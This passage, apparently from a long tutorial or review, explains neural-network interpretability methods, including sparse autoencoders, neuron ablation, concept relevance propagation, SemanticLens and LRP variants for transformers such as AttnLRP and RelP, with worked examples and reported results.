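$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1).$$

If only a cat is present, A and B are both 1 and the result is 1. If only a car is present, A is 1 and B is 0, so the result is 0. But if a cat and a dog appear together, all four neurons are active, and the network detects all six features at once. The arrangement works only when features seldom occur together, the condition Olah and colleagues give for cars and dogs. Larger layers have room for far more features, because although a layer with $n$ neurons has only $n$ directions exactly at right angles, the number of directions almost at right angles grows exponentially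 with $n$.

On this account, researchers looking for single meanings should study directions, which are particular combinations of neurons, rather than individual neurons. In the example, the direction for "cat" is (1, 1, 0, 0).

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to find those directions without being told what they mean. Its input is the list of activations $\mathbf{a}$ from one layer of the network under study. It turns them into a longer list $\mathbf{f}$, with one entry for each candidate feature, and then tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

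$$\mathbf{f}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}),\qquad \hat{\mathbf{a}}=V\mathbf{f}.$$

$W$ and $V$ are tables of weights, $\mathbf{b}$ is a list of biases, and $\hat{\mathbf{a}}$ is the rebuilt version of $\mathbf{a}$. In the standard form, training adjusts all of these to make the following sum as small as possible over many inputs:

$$\|\mathbf{a}-\hat{\mathbf{a}}\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the entries of $\mathbf{f}$, which keeps most of them at zero, so that only a few features account for each input. This is why the autoencoder is called sparse. The columns of $V$ are the directions. Their length is usually fixed at 1, because otherwise training could make the penalty tiny by shrinking the entries of $\mathbf{f}$ and lengthening the columns.

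In the four-neuron example, a cat produces the activations (1, 1, 0, 0). The autoencoder could rebuild them from two features, one for neuron A and one for neuron B, each with a value of 1, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. With a single feature in the direction of "cat", the value is $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$. The penalty therefore favours the meaningful combination over the separate neurons. However, the user has to choose $\lambda$ and the number of features, and the rest of the network may not use the description with the fewest features.

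Evidence from image networks supports the idea of directions better than it supports sparse autoencoders as a way of finding them. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) studied a layer of 256 channels in a ResNet-50 network. They scored each direction by how similar the five images that activated it most were to one another, as judged by a second network. Directions from K-means, which sorts the activations into groups and uses their centres, scored higher than single channels. They also scored higher than directions from an early sparse autoencoder (−0.0159 against −0.0188, in arbitrary units). The similarity score matched human judgements reasonably well only in the network's earlier layers, so the researchers used one of those.

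This fits with the rotation experiment, since mixtures of channels learned from the activations can be easier to interpret than the channels themselves, even though random mixtures are harder. Later work on image networks has kept looking for better directions. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) learned 512 pairs of directions for one layer of ResNet-18 and scored them with network dissection. Of these, 407 passed the threshold of 0.04, the same low threshold as in 2017, and together they matched 269 different concepts.

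Sparse autoencoders became best known through language models. In 2024 Anthropic used them to extract millions of features from its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and in 2025 it used a related method to get the features for its attribution graphs. But in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple linear classifiers at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts, and cut back its research on them. Because a linear classifier needs labelled examples of what it should detect, sparse autoencoders remain more useful for exploring a model when nobody knows which features to look for.

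### Deleting neurons

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ran the deletion experiments in which selective neurons turned out to matter no more than others. They deleted a neuron by fixing its activation at zero, and they measured how strongly each neuron favoured one class of image:

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}.$$

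Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activation for the class that excites it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all the other classes. A neuron that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, while one that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so deleting the more selective channels tended to do less damage.

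Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. As the researchers deleted neurons, these networks lost accuracy faster than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same unaltered photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood deletion better than the five that did worst.

How important a neuron appears depends on how the damage from deleting it is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that deleting one neuron hardly affects overall accuracy, but found that it can severely affect a few classes. Overall accuracy barely changes because it averages over all classes. In a network with 365 equally common classes, complete failure on one class lowers it by at most 0.27 percentage points.

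In 2020, Bau and colleagues tested how well a network could distinguish ski resorts from other scenes, using a balanced test where guessing is right half the time. The four channels that mattered most for this task, out of 512 in the layer, detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Deleting these four reduced accuracy from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Deleting the top 20 reduced it to 53.5 percent, but accuracy over all 365 scene types barely changed, from 53.3 to 52.6 percent. With only those 20 channels left, the network still recognised ski resorts with 77.7 percent accuracy.

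The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Morcos and colleagues measured selectivity for whole classes and note that they did not examine selectivity for features. A snow detector responds to ski resorts, glaciers and mountain cabins, so its class selectivity may be modest even though what it detects is clear. Bau and colleagues found that the channels that best matched a concept also mattered to the most classes.

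Deleting a neuron may also have no effect if another neuron carries the same information, even though the network needs one of the two. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests that reliance on deleting single neurons may explain why studies of selectivity disagree. It adds that deletion can show only what a trained network uses, not what it had to learn. To get around this, Leavitt and Morcos added a penalty for class selectivity during training. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), networks did not need class-selective neurons, and in some cases worked better with less selectivity. In a follow-up, lower selectivity also made networks more robust to naturally occurring image damage. The penalty applied only to selectivity for classes, so these experiments do not show whether a network could do without neurons that detect snow or wheels.

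## Can a decision be explained by the features the network has learned?

A researcher may know that a channel detects snow, and that deleting it harms the recognition of ski resorts, but still not know what produced the label on a particular photograph. A heatmap shows which parts of the photograph influenced the label, but not which features the network recognised there. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture that a network labelled "Northern Flicker", a kind of woodpecker. The LRP heatmap marks mainly the bird's head, with its black eye and red stripe. It doesn't show whether the network used the stripe's colour, its shape or both, or how much the eye counted compared with the feathers. Heatmaps for other bird species nearly always mark the head or upper body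 too, so location explains little about how the network tells the species apart.

### One heatmap for each channel

Concept relevance propagation (CRP) is a small change to LRP. ("Concept" is the researchers' word for a feature.) When the backward pass reaches a chosen layer, the program keeps the relevance of one channel, sets the relevance of every other channel in that layer to zero, and continues down to the pixels by the usual rules. With the basic rule this is

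$$R_{i\leftarrow j}=\frac{x_iw_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}w_{i'j}}\;m_j\,R_j,$$

where $m_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to the chosen channel and 0 if it does not. The result is a heatmap for that channel alone.

In the small network from the earlier sections, separate heatmaps for $h_1$ and $h_2$ would show the two effects of $x_1$ that cancel in the ordinary heatmap. The values in each heatmap add up to the relevance of its channel, as long as the rules conserve relevance, and the program ranks the channels by these totals. Achtibat and colleagues thus take the filtering that Montavon and colleagues had recommended and apply it to every important channel. They also add example images that show what each channel detects.

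For the flicker, the most relevant channels in one middle layer included two for dotted textures, one for red spots and one for black eyes. Their heatmaps showed the dots on the bird's torso and the red spot and the eye on its head. The dotted texture mattered most to this decision, although the ordinary heatmap drew attention to the head. Colour intensity can mislead because a small feature concentrates its relevance in a few pixels. In a picture of a dog, the eye was bright red in the heatmap, but the fur had more relevance in total.

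### A bee-eater, from the score to the pixels

In another example, Achtibat and colleagues trace a decision through several layers of VGG-16. The network labelled a photograph "bee eater", a brightly coloured bird. The backward pass starts from the score for that label alone. At the last convolutional layer, the program keeps only the relevance of channel 102, whose example images show animals on branches. It then passes that relevance down one layer and adds up how much each channel there receives.

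The channels that received the most relevance in this layer and the one below it fall into two groups. Some respond to horizontal wood or brown, knobby surfaces, and others to colourful feathers or threads. A single backward pass mixes the lower channels' contributions, so the program must run a further pass for each lower channel, keeping only that channel and channel 102. Each of these passes produces its own heatmap of the pixels.

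The perch therefore counted as evidence for the bird, at least through this channel. But the researchers chose channel 102 themselves, and the published graph shows only the two strongest contributors at each step. Its percentages are shares of channel 102's relevance, so they don't measure how much of the whole "bee eater" score depended on the branch.

### Why relevance selects better examples

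The name "animal on branch" comes from looking at example images. These are usually the images that activate the channel most, but Achtibat and colleagues pick those in which the channel receives the most relevance. Activation depends only on the layers below a channel, while relevance also depends on what the layers above do with its output.

An input can be very active and still receive no relevance. Suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-2x_2)$. If one photograph gives $x_1=10$ and $x_2=6$, the sum is −2, so the output is zero and $x_1$ receives no relevance. If another gives $x_1=3$ and $x_2=0$, the output is 3 and all of its relevance goes to $x_1$. The first photograph therefore ranks higher by the activation of $x_1$, but the second ranks higher by the relevance of $x_1$. In one channel of a ResNet, the correlation between the neurons' average activation and their average relevance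 was only 0.111.

The choice can change what a channel appears to detect. These are three channels from two versions of VGG-16:

| Channel | Highest activation | Highest relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | brightly coloured cars, bananas, artichokes | alligators, limousines, crocodiles, mostly grey |
| 361 | thin white lines, as in spider webs and whiskers | written characters |
| 323 | dogs' legs with long fur | scenes in and around the sea |

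Channel 350 responds to coarse patterns, and the network uses it mainly for reptile scales. In the alligator picture where it was most relevant, it ranked second in its layer, with 5.1 percent of the relevance (ignoring signs). In the ambulance picture that activated it most, it ranked 27th, with 0.8 percent. The dogs' legs appear for channel 323 only if the program ranks images by the highest activation in the channel. If it ranks them by the sum of the activations, sea scenes appear there too. Selecting images by relevance depended less on this choice.

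The researchers found a Clever Hans effect through channel 361, which the network used to detect faint watermarks on pictures of safes, whistles, mops, can openers and several other objects. When they silenced the 20 most relevant channels in the watermarked part of one picture, the network still recognised the safe, so the watermark had helped but was not decisive. The same channel also detects the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs. Someone who looked only at the most relevant examples might think it detected only watermarks, delete it, and make the network worse at recognising pumas. Achtibat and colleagues sensibly recommend also looking at the examples that activate the channel most strongly. Faults in the LRP rule can also affect which examples are chosen by relevance.

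Relevance can distinguish channels that look redundant from their activations. Four channels in another layer all responded to buttons or keys. For a picture of a remote control, the two that detect round buttons had positive relevance and the one that detects keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were almost reversed.

### The user study

Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps people without a background in AI. They trained two VGG-16 networks, one of which had learned to use a thick black border around a picture. In September 2022 they recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned 25 to each of five explanation methods: CRP with examples chosen by relevance, plain LRP, Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values. Participants looked at explanations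 of pictures with the border and judged whether the border had affected the network's answer.

| Method | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

Grad-CAM came second of the five and integrated gradients last. CRP's lead is large, but the participants knew about the border and only had to check for it, which is easier than discovering an unknown shortcut. Even with CRP, participants blamed the border in 27 percent of the cases where it had no effect. The CRP group saw both channel heatmaps and example images, so the study can't separate their benefits. The group with integrated gradients was the most confident, at about 77 percent, and CRP's explanations got the lowest ratings for clarity.

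Some explanations remain hard to interpret. For a picture of a koala, four of the five most relevant channels had heatmaps on the animal's face, but their examples didn't make clear what they detected there. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection* (2023) extends CRP to networks that outline or box objects. For these networks, an ordinary heatmap mostly repeats the outline the network has already drawn. Fraunhofer HHI's *Concept Relevance Propagation* reports that applying CRP revealed features in the background instead of the object.

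### SemanticLens

CRP leaves a person to look at the examples for every channel, and large networks have thousands of channels. SemanticLens gives this work to a second model. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use versions of CLIP, which gives a picture and a fitting caption similar lists of numbers, called vectors. For each neuron $k$, the program collects a set $E_k$ of example images, crops them with CRP to the part that excited the neuron, and averages the vectors that the second model $F$ produces:

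$$\boldsymbol{\vartheta}_k=\frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{\mathbf{x}\in E_k}F(\mathbf{x}).$$

On ImageNet, 30 images per neuron were enough for the average to stabilize. Dreyer and colleagues choose these images by activation, despite the earlier argument for choosing them by relevance. They use relevance afterwards to find which neurons mattered to a decision.

Each neuron now has a vector in the same space as words, so a user can search for neurons by typing text. The program converts a query such as "watermark" into a vector and looks for neurons with similar vectors. It measures similarity by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, then subtracts the neuron's similarity to an empty text, since some neurons are fairly close to any text. To name the neurons automatically, the program compares each one with a list of labels and assigns the best match, or no label if none fits better than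 the empty text.

In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, this search found neurons for watermarks, for hijabs and for people with dark skin. The network used the dark-skin neuron to recognise steel drums. More than a hundred neurons matched "dog", but none matched the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford. The method can also compare networks. A less thoroughly trained ResNet-50 used one mop-like feature to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat. The better-trained network had a separate feature for the dog.

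Looking more closely at the "ox" category, Dreyer and colleagues found that the network relied partly on palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in photographs of oxen. To test this, they generated pictures with these features but no ox. With one such feature per picture, the "ox" score separated the generated pictures from photographs of real oxen almost perfectly. With all three together, "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. These experiments support the finding better than the similarity scores do. The method still needs people, although Dreyer and colleagues describe it as working without human input. Some of these features matched no label on the list, so someone had to look at the examples to identify them.

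### The audit of a melanoma classifier

The medical audit examined a VGG-16 network that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other skin lesions. Doctors look for asymmetry, an irregular border, varied colour, a large diameter and change over time. Dreyer and colleagues wrote one list describing such signs and another of things that should not matter, such as hair, rulers and plasters. They then used a version of CLIP trained on skin lesions to match both lists to the network's neurons.

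The network had learned some of the medical signs, including a blue-white veil over the lesion. It also had neurons for rulers, blue plasters and reddened skin. According to CRP, the plasters and red skin counted strongly towards "not melanoma", and the rulers slightly towards melanoma.

To repair the network, the researchers deleted 40 of the 512 neurons in its second-to-last layer and, separately, retrained it after removing images with artefacts and pasting artefacts onto others at random. Both repairs improved accuracy on images without artefacts, and for melanoma it rose from 71.4 to 72.8 percent. Deletion barely reduced the network's sensitivity to the artefacts, while retraining reduced it much more. After deletion, the network's accuracy on harmless lesions still fell by more than 20 percent when the researchers tinted the images red.

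This result raises doubts about the audit as well as the repair. If red skin counts towards "not melanoma", a red tint should make harmless lesions easier to classify correctly, but it made them harder. Perhaps the artificial tint differs from naturally red skin, or colour also affects the score through neurons that nobody labelled "red skin". Either way, the neurons with that label did not account for all of colour's effect on the diagnosis.

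Other melanoma classifiers have similar faults. In an audit described in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), pink skin around the lesion or the presence of hair influenced at least one of the classifiers audited. Pinkness may come only from a photograph's lighting. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since searched for important visual features in large models that handle both images and text, again mainly with skin lesions.

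### Mixed meanings and wrong names

SemanticLens can mislabel a polysemantic neuron because it averages the vectors of the neuron's examples. Suppose half of the examples show cats, with the vector (1, 0), and half show cars, with the vector (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5), which has a similarity of only 0.71 to either. The best match might be "cat in a car", which the neuron may never have detected. Dreyer and colleagues therefore measure mixed meanings by splitting the examples into two groups and subtracting the similarity of the groups from 1. The cat-and-car neuron scores $1-0=1$, the value for two unrelated meanings. Their computed measures agreed fairly well with people's judgements (correlations above 0.74), but a high score is only a warning. Sparse autoencoders may provide units that mix fewer meanings, and SemanticLens can process those too.

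CRP can separate some of a channel's mixed meanings by choosing examples for one class at a time. One channel was most relevant to strawberries, ambulances and hens. Its examples showed red berries for strawberries, red stripes for ambulances, and red combs and wattles for hens.

People also give features the wrong names. Achtibat and colleagues report that a red dot on a bird's head distracted them when they looked at one channel's full-size example images. The heatmaps showed that the channel responded to stripes on the bird's breast.

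A second model makes the same kind of mistake. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a feature that SemanticLens named "spider", although it responded to the web. Almost all its top examples contained both. Their remedy pairs each example with a similar image that hardly excites the neuron, such as a spider without a web, and subtracts what the two share:

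$$\mathbf{v}=\mathbf{p}-\gamma\,(\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{n})\,\mathbf{n}.$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{n}$ are the vectors of the exciting and the unexciting image, each of length 1, and $\gamma$ sets how much to subtract. For example, if the first number stands for "web" and the second for "spider", $\mathbf{p}=(0.6,0.8)$ is closer to "spider". With $\mathbf{n}=(0,1)$ and $\gamma=1$, the result is $(0.6,0)$, which is closer to "web". Subtracting too much creates new errors. A feature that SemanticLens had correctly named "elephant" became "elephant tree", because its comparison images showed other animals and the subtraction removed what they had in common with elephants.

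Bouanani and colleagues tested each name by generating pictures from it and dividing the neuron's average activation on those pictures by its highest activation on any real photograph. For 200 channels of a ResNet-50, SemanticLens scored 28 percent and the new method 34 percent, or 41 percent with extra candidate names from a model that had seen both sets of images. Comparing an average with a single highest value is strict, so 41 percent is not necessarily a poor result. But a name that is too narrow can pass the test, as "poodle" would for a neuron that responds to all dogs, because the neuron would also respond to generated poodles.

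*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) checked whether common measures of explanation quality give a lower score when someone removes correct labels from images or adds wrong ones. Most measures failed at least one of these checks. People can judge the explanations instead, and *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduced the estimated cost of this from $108,000 to $720. That study compared five naming methods, and Linear Explanations, which describes a neuron by a weighted combination of concepts, did best by a sizeable margin. In tests by Bouanani and colleagues, the same method did best on a measure that covered a neuron's whole range of activation, but not on one that used generated pictures.

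Names are hardest to check in specialised fields. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model and an image generator to revise a neuron's name repeatedly, but suitable generators may not exist for medical or satellite images. For skin lesions, Bouanani and colleagues had to use one model to propose names, a second to assign them and a third to judge the result. The best correlation between a neuron's activation and the third model's rating of how well each image fitted the name was about 0.25, compared with 0.20 for SemanticLens. These models can share blind spots or have shortcuts of their own, as CLIP did when it rated two garbage trucks as similar because of a logo.

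## Does the decomposition work on language models?

The networks in the earlier sections mostly compute weighted sums and replace negative results with zero, and LRP's rules suit those two operations. Language models are transformers, which also multiply computed numbers together and rescale each number according to the size of its neighbours. Extending the basic rule to these steps in the obvious way can double the relevance or remove almost all of it.

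### What breaks the older rules

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. It then scores every token in its vocabulary, and a higher score means the token is more likely to come next. LRP starts from one of these scores and works back to the text so far, so the heatmap colours words instead of pixels.

Tokens exchange information through attention. For each token the network computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of the current token with the keys of the others, which gives a match score $s_i$ for each token $i$. A function called softmax turns the match scores into attention weights $A_i$, and the result $o$ is the weighted sum of the values $v_i$:

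$$A_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}},\qquad o=\sum_i A_iv_i.$$

Each layer of a model runs many of these calculations, called attention heads, in parallel. The layer then applies a feed-forward block, a small ordinary network that processes each token separately. Normalisation steps between these parts keep the activations in a standard range by dividing them by a measure of their spread.

Training fixes an ordinary weight, but the network computes attention weights anew for each text. The product $A_iv_i$ therefore has two computed factors, and it isn't obvious which should receive the product's relevance. For example, an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 4 give a product of 2, which might have a relevance of 2.

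| Rule | Attention weight (0.5) | Value (4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Attention weight treated as fixed | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Equal split | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Gradient times input counts the product twice, because the score would fall by 2 if either factor dropped to zero. The other two rules both conserve the total but produce different heatmaps. Relevance on the value flows back to the token that supplied the information, while relevance on the attention weight flows back through the queries and keys to whatever made the network draw on that token. If a question mentions 1922 and the model copies a height from a passage about that year, relevance on the value marks the height, and relevance on the attention weight may also mark "1922".

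Softmax and normalisation cause a different problem, because each output depends on all the inputs. Attention weights always add up to 1, so raising one match score lowers every other weight. In a normalisation step, doubling all the inputs leaves the outputs unchanged. The gradient correctly reflects this, so gradient times input adds up to almost zero.

### Holding the attention weights fixed

In an early study, *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues used LRP to measure how relevant each attention head was. They avoided part of the difficulty by stopping the backward pass at the layer they were studying.

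Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out where the total goes wrong. For the normalisation step known as LayerNorm, they proved that gradient times input obeys

$$\sum_i R(x_i)=\left(1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the values before and after the step, $\mathrm{Var}[x]$ is the variance of the inputs and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of one millionth, about a millionth of the relevance survives. In attention heads, the error depends on how the match scores vary together with the token vectors. The network computes the scores from those same vectors, so the error will rarely be zero.

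Their remedy is to treat both the attention weights and the divisor in LayerNorm as constants during the explanation. Each step is then a weighted sum, so the basic rule applies. A programmer only has to stop the deep learning library from computing derivatives through those quantities and run gradient times input as usual. On short film reviews this took 0.012 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.017 for plain gradient times input, because there were fewer derivatives to compute.

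Ali and colleagues tested the method on seven collections of text and two of graphs. For text, they began with a sentence of blank tokens, restored the real words in order of relevance, and averaged the probability of the right answer along the way. These are some of the results, where higher is better:

| What the explanation holds fixed | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Hate speech in tweets |
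|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (gradient times input) | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.772 |
| Attention weights | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.797 |
| Divisor in LayerNorm | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.829 |
| Both | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.838 |

Most of the improvement comes from repairing LayerNorm, a rescaling step, rather than attention, which gives transformers their reputation for being hard to explain. Fixing only the attention weights helped a little on two of these collections and made results slightly worse on the third.

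Ali and colleagues also used the method to look for bias in DistilBERT, a small language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They found no consistent difference between male and female names. Common Western male names such as "Lee" and "Barry" did the most to push a review towards "positive", while "Chan", "Castro" and "Saddam Hussein" did the most to push it towards "negative". They chose not to test this by swapping names in sentences, since artificial sentences may be unlike the training data. That worry is reasonable, but an edit of this kind confirmed the suspicion about the copyright tag on the horse photographs, and the effect of the names has not been tested in this way.

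The method treats attention weights as constants, so it assigns no relevance to queries and keys and cannot explain why the network attended to one word more than another. Arras and colleagues point out that it also had no rule for the non-linear step in the feed-forward blocks and used the gradient instead. The usual fix is to pass relevance through that step unchanged, as LRP does with ReLU.

### AttnLRP

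In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) tried to propagate relevance through the whole attention calculation. They kept the treatment of normalisation and added rules for products and for softmax.

For products they use the equal split, and justify it with Shapley values. If the baseline is zero, removing either factor removes the whole product, so both get equal credit. This holds whatever the size of the factors, so 0.5 times 4 and 0.001 times 2,000 both split their relevance in half. The result can depend on how a program groups the same multiplications. If it multiplies three numbers in one step, each gets a third of the relevance, but if it multiplies the first two and then brings in the third, the third gets half and the others a quarter each.

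For softmax, the rule comes from a Taylor expansion at the actual input:

$$R(s_i)=s_i\Big(R(A_i)-A_i\sum_k R(A_k)\Big).$$

Suppose two tokens each have a match score of 2, so each has an attention weight of 0.5. A relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second. The first score then gets $2(1-0.5)=1$ and the second gets $2(0-0.5)=-1$, which is negative because the second token was competing with the first. But the total is 0 instead of 1. Achtibat and colleagues assign the difference to a hidden bias, because softmax still gives positive weights when all its inputs are zero.

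A drawback of the rule is that adding the same number to every match score changes the relevances, even though it never changes the attention weights. If both scores in the example were 0 instead of 2, the network would behave identically, but both relevances would be 0.

However, forcing the softmax step to conserve relevance can be much worse. Older versions of LRP did this by spreading the missing relevance evenly over the inputs or by passing it straight through. Some of it then goes to a match score close to zero, and becomes extremely large when the next step divides by that score. Achtibat and colleagues compared the methods on a question about how high an expedition climbed on Mount Everest in 1922. AttnLRP's relevances lay between −4 and 4, while those of the two conserving versions reached $10^{15}$ and looked like random noise. The method of Ali and colleagues was stable but put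 much of its relevance on the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about Everest.

The main comparison used perturbation tests on LLaMA 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The score was the gap between the results of removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first. The researchers also gave a larger model, Mixtral 8x7b, questions about a passage and checked how often the strongest token in the heatmap was part of the correct answer.

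| Method | Film reviews (LLaMA 2) | Next word in Wikipedia (LLaMA 2) | Strongest token in the answer (Mixtral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.07 | 3% |
| Gradient times input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 68% |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 | 91% |
| Ali and colleagues | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 96% |

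AttnLRP came first in all three columns. On Mixtral, however, a method that suppresses one token at a time inside the attention layers was better at covering the whole answer, with an overlap score of 0.83 against AttnLRP's 0.72. The test also assumes that the model used only the words of the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues admit is not quite true.

Only part of the 46-point lead over Ali and colleagues on Mixtral comes from the attention rules. Newer models also multiply computed quantities outside attention. Many have gated feed-forward blocks, in which one half of the block scales the output of the other, and Mixtral also has a routing step that uses softmax to choose which of several feed-forward blocks process a token. When Achtibat and colleagues added their rules in stages, the attention rules raised the result from 50 to 70 percent, the rules for gated blocks raised it to 78,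 and those for routing raised it to 96. Ali and colleagues did not discuss gates or routing, so Achtibat and colleagues had to extend the older method to cover them. On Flan-T5, which has neither, the two methods scored 94 and 91 percent.

The choice mattered even less on a vision transformer. With the gamma rule in the linear layers, the older method scored 6.06 and AttnLRP scored 6.19. Without the rule, the older method scored only 2.53. Achtibat and colleagues suggest skipping softmax in such networks if speed is important. They needed the gamma rule only for images, because heatmaps of text had no visible noise.

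LRP's efficiency matters more for language models than for image networks. It needs two forward passes and one backward pass for a text of any length, when the program recomputes some activations to save memory. A method that removes tokens one by one needs a forward pass for each, so a text of 4,000 tokens takes 4,000 passes. But removing a token is the most direct way to learn its effect, and LRP does not always give the same result, as the title of *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) indicates.

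Explaining a longer answer takes more computation or gives a less detailed explanation. A language model makes a separate prediction for every token, so an answer of 500 tokens has 500 explanations. For Mixtral's full-sentence answers, Achtibat and colleagues selected the tokens that contained the answer and added up those tokens' heatmaps. A program can compute this sum in one backward pass, but the sum doesn't show which word of the question influenced which word of the answer.

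AttnLRP also assigns relevance to the neurons inside the model. Given the words "The ice bear lives in the", the small model Phi-1.5 continued with "Arctic". Neuron 3948 in layer 17 was among the most relevant. The sentences that activated it most were about cold weather, and its outgoing weights raised the scores of words such as "freezing" and "skiing". When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". The experiment confirms what these neurons promote, but it is weaker evidence about why the model chose "Arctic", because forcing a neuron far above its normal activation can produce effects it never has in ordinary use.

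### Relevance and word position

Attention alone would not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", so transformers need a separate signal for each token's position. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier versions of LRP gave this signal no relevance of its own.

In older models, the network adds a position vector $P_i$ to the vector $E_i$ that represents the word, so the first layer receives $z_i=E_i+P_i$. Bakish and colleagues divide the relevance in proportion to the two parts, entry by entry:

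$$R(P_i)=\frac{P_i}{E_i+P_i+\epsilon}\,R(z_i).$$

If the word contributes 3 to an entry and the position contributes 1, a relevance of 2 splits into 1.5 for the word and 0.5 for the position. Keeping only the word's share loses a quarter of the relevance.

Newer models such as LLaMA use rotary encoding instead. In every layer, the network rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so their match score reflects the distance between the two tokens. This again multiplies two quantities, a rotation and a vector, and Bakish and colleagues assign half the relevance to the rotation. They collect this positional relevance separately in each layer and add it to the token's own relevance at the end. The method requires a version of LRP that sends relevance through queries and keys, such as AttnLRP. The rule of Ali and colleagues sends none through them, so it would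 leave no positional relevance to collect.

Bakish and colleagues report that their method clearly outperformed AttnLRP in perturbation tests on text and images, including tests with LLaMA 3. In some cases, the relevance of the positions alone beat the best existing methods. A map of positions still identifies words, because every position holds one, but it is surprising that it did better than a map based on the words themselves.

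The argument about lost relevance is weaker than these results. In models that add position vectors at the start, relevance is lost only if the program discards the position's share. Ali and colleagues measured relevance on the sum $z_i$ when they checked conservation, so none was missing. Bakish and colleagues also break conservation themselves in the last step by adding up only the positive relevances. A token with 3 units of evidence for an answer and 2 against it therefore gets a score of 3 instead of 1.

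### Finding the components behind a behaviour

Researchers who study language models are often more interested in which parts of the network produce a behaviour than in which input words do. The standard method is activation patching, which runs the model on two similar texts, copies one component's activation from the second run into the first, and records how the output changes. This measures the component's effect directly but requires a separate run for each component.

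Attribution patching is a shortcut that estimates all the effects at once from the gradient. If $n$ is a component's activation and $\mathcal{L}$ is the quantity of interest, such as the difference between two output scores, the estimate is

$$\big(n_{\text{patch}}-n_{\text{original}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) modifies attribution patching, which co-author Neel Nanda introduced in 2022. It replaces the derivative with a coefficient $\rho$ from LRP, which is the component's relevance divided by its activation. The method still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

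A small example shows when this helps. Suppose an activation of 2 feeds both sides of a multiplication, so the score is $2\times2=4$. If the activation falls to 0, the score falls by 4. The derivative is 4, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 8. LRP's equal split gives a coefficient $\rho$ of 2, which correctly predicts a fall of 4. But if the activation rises to 3, the score rises by 5, and attribution patching's estimate of 4 is closer than LRP's estimate of 2. Here LRP's coefficient is the average slope of the score between zero and the present activation, while the gradient is the slope at the present activation. Experiments are needed to find out which method works better in a real model.

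Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used texts such as "Then, Tom and Anna went to the market. Tom gave an apple to", which the model should continue with "Anna". They paired each text with a copy in which the two names are swapped. Across 100 pairs and eight models, they compared two shortcuts, attribution patching and RelP, with activation patching. The most striking result was in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the activation patching results was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

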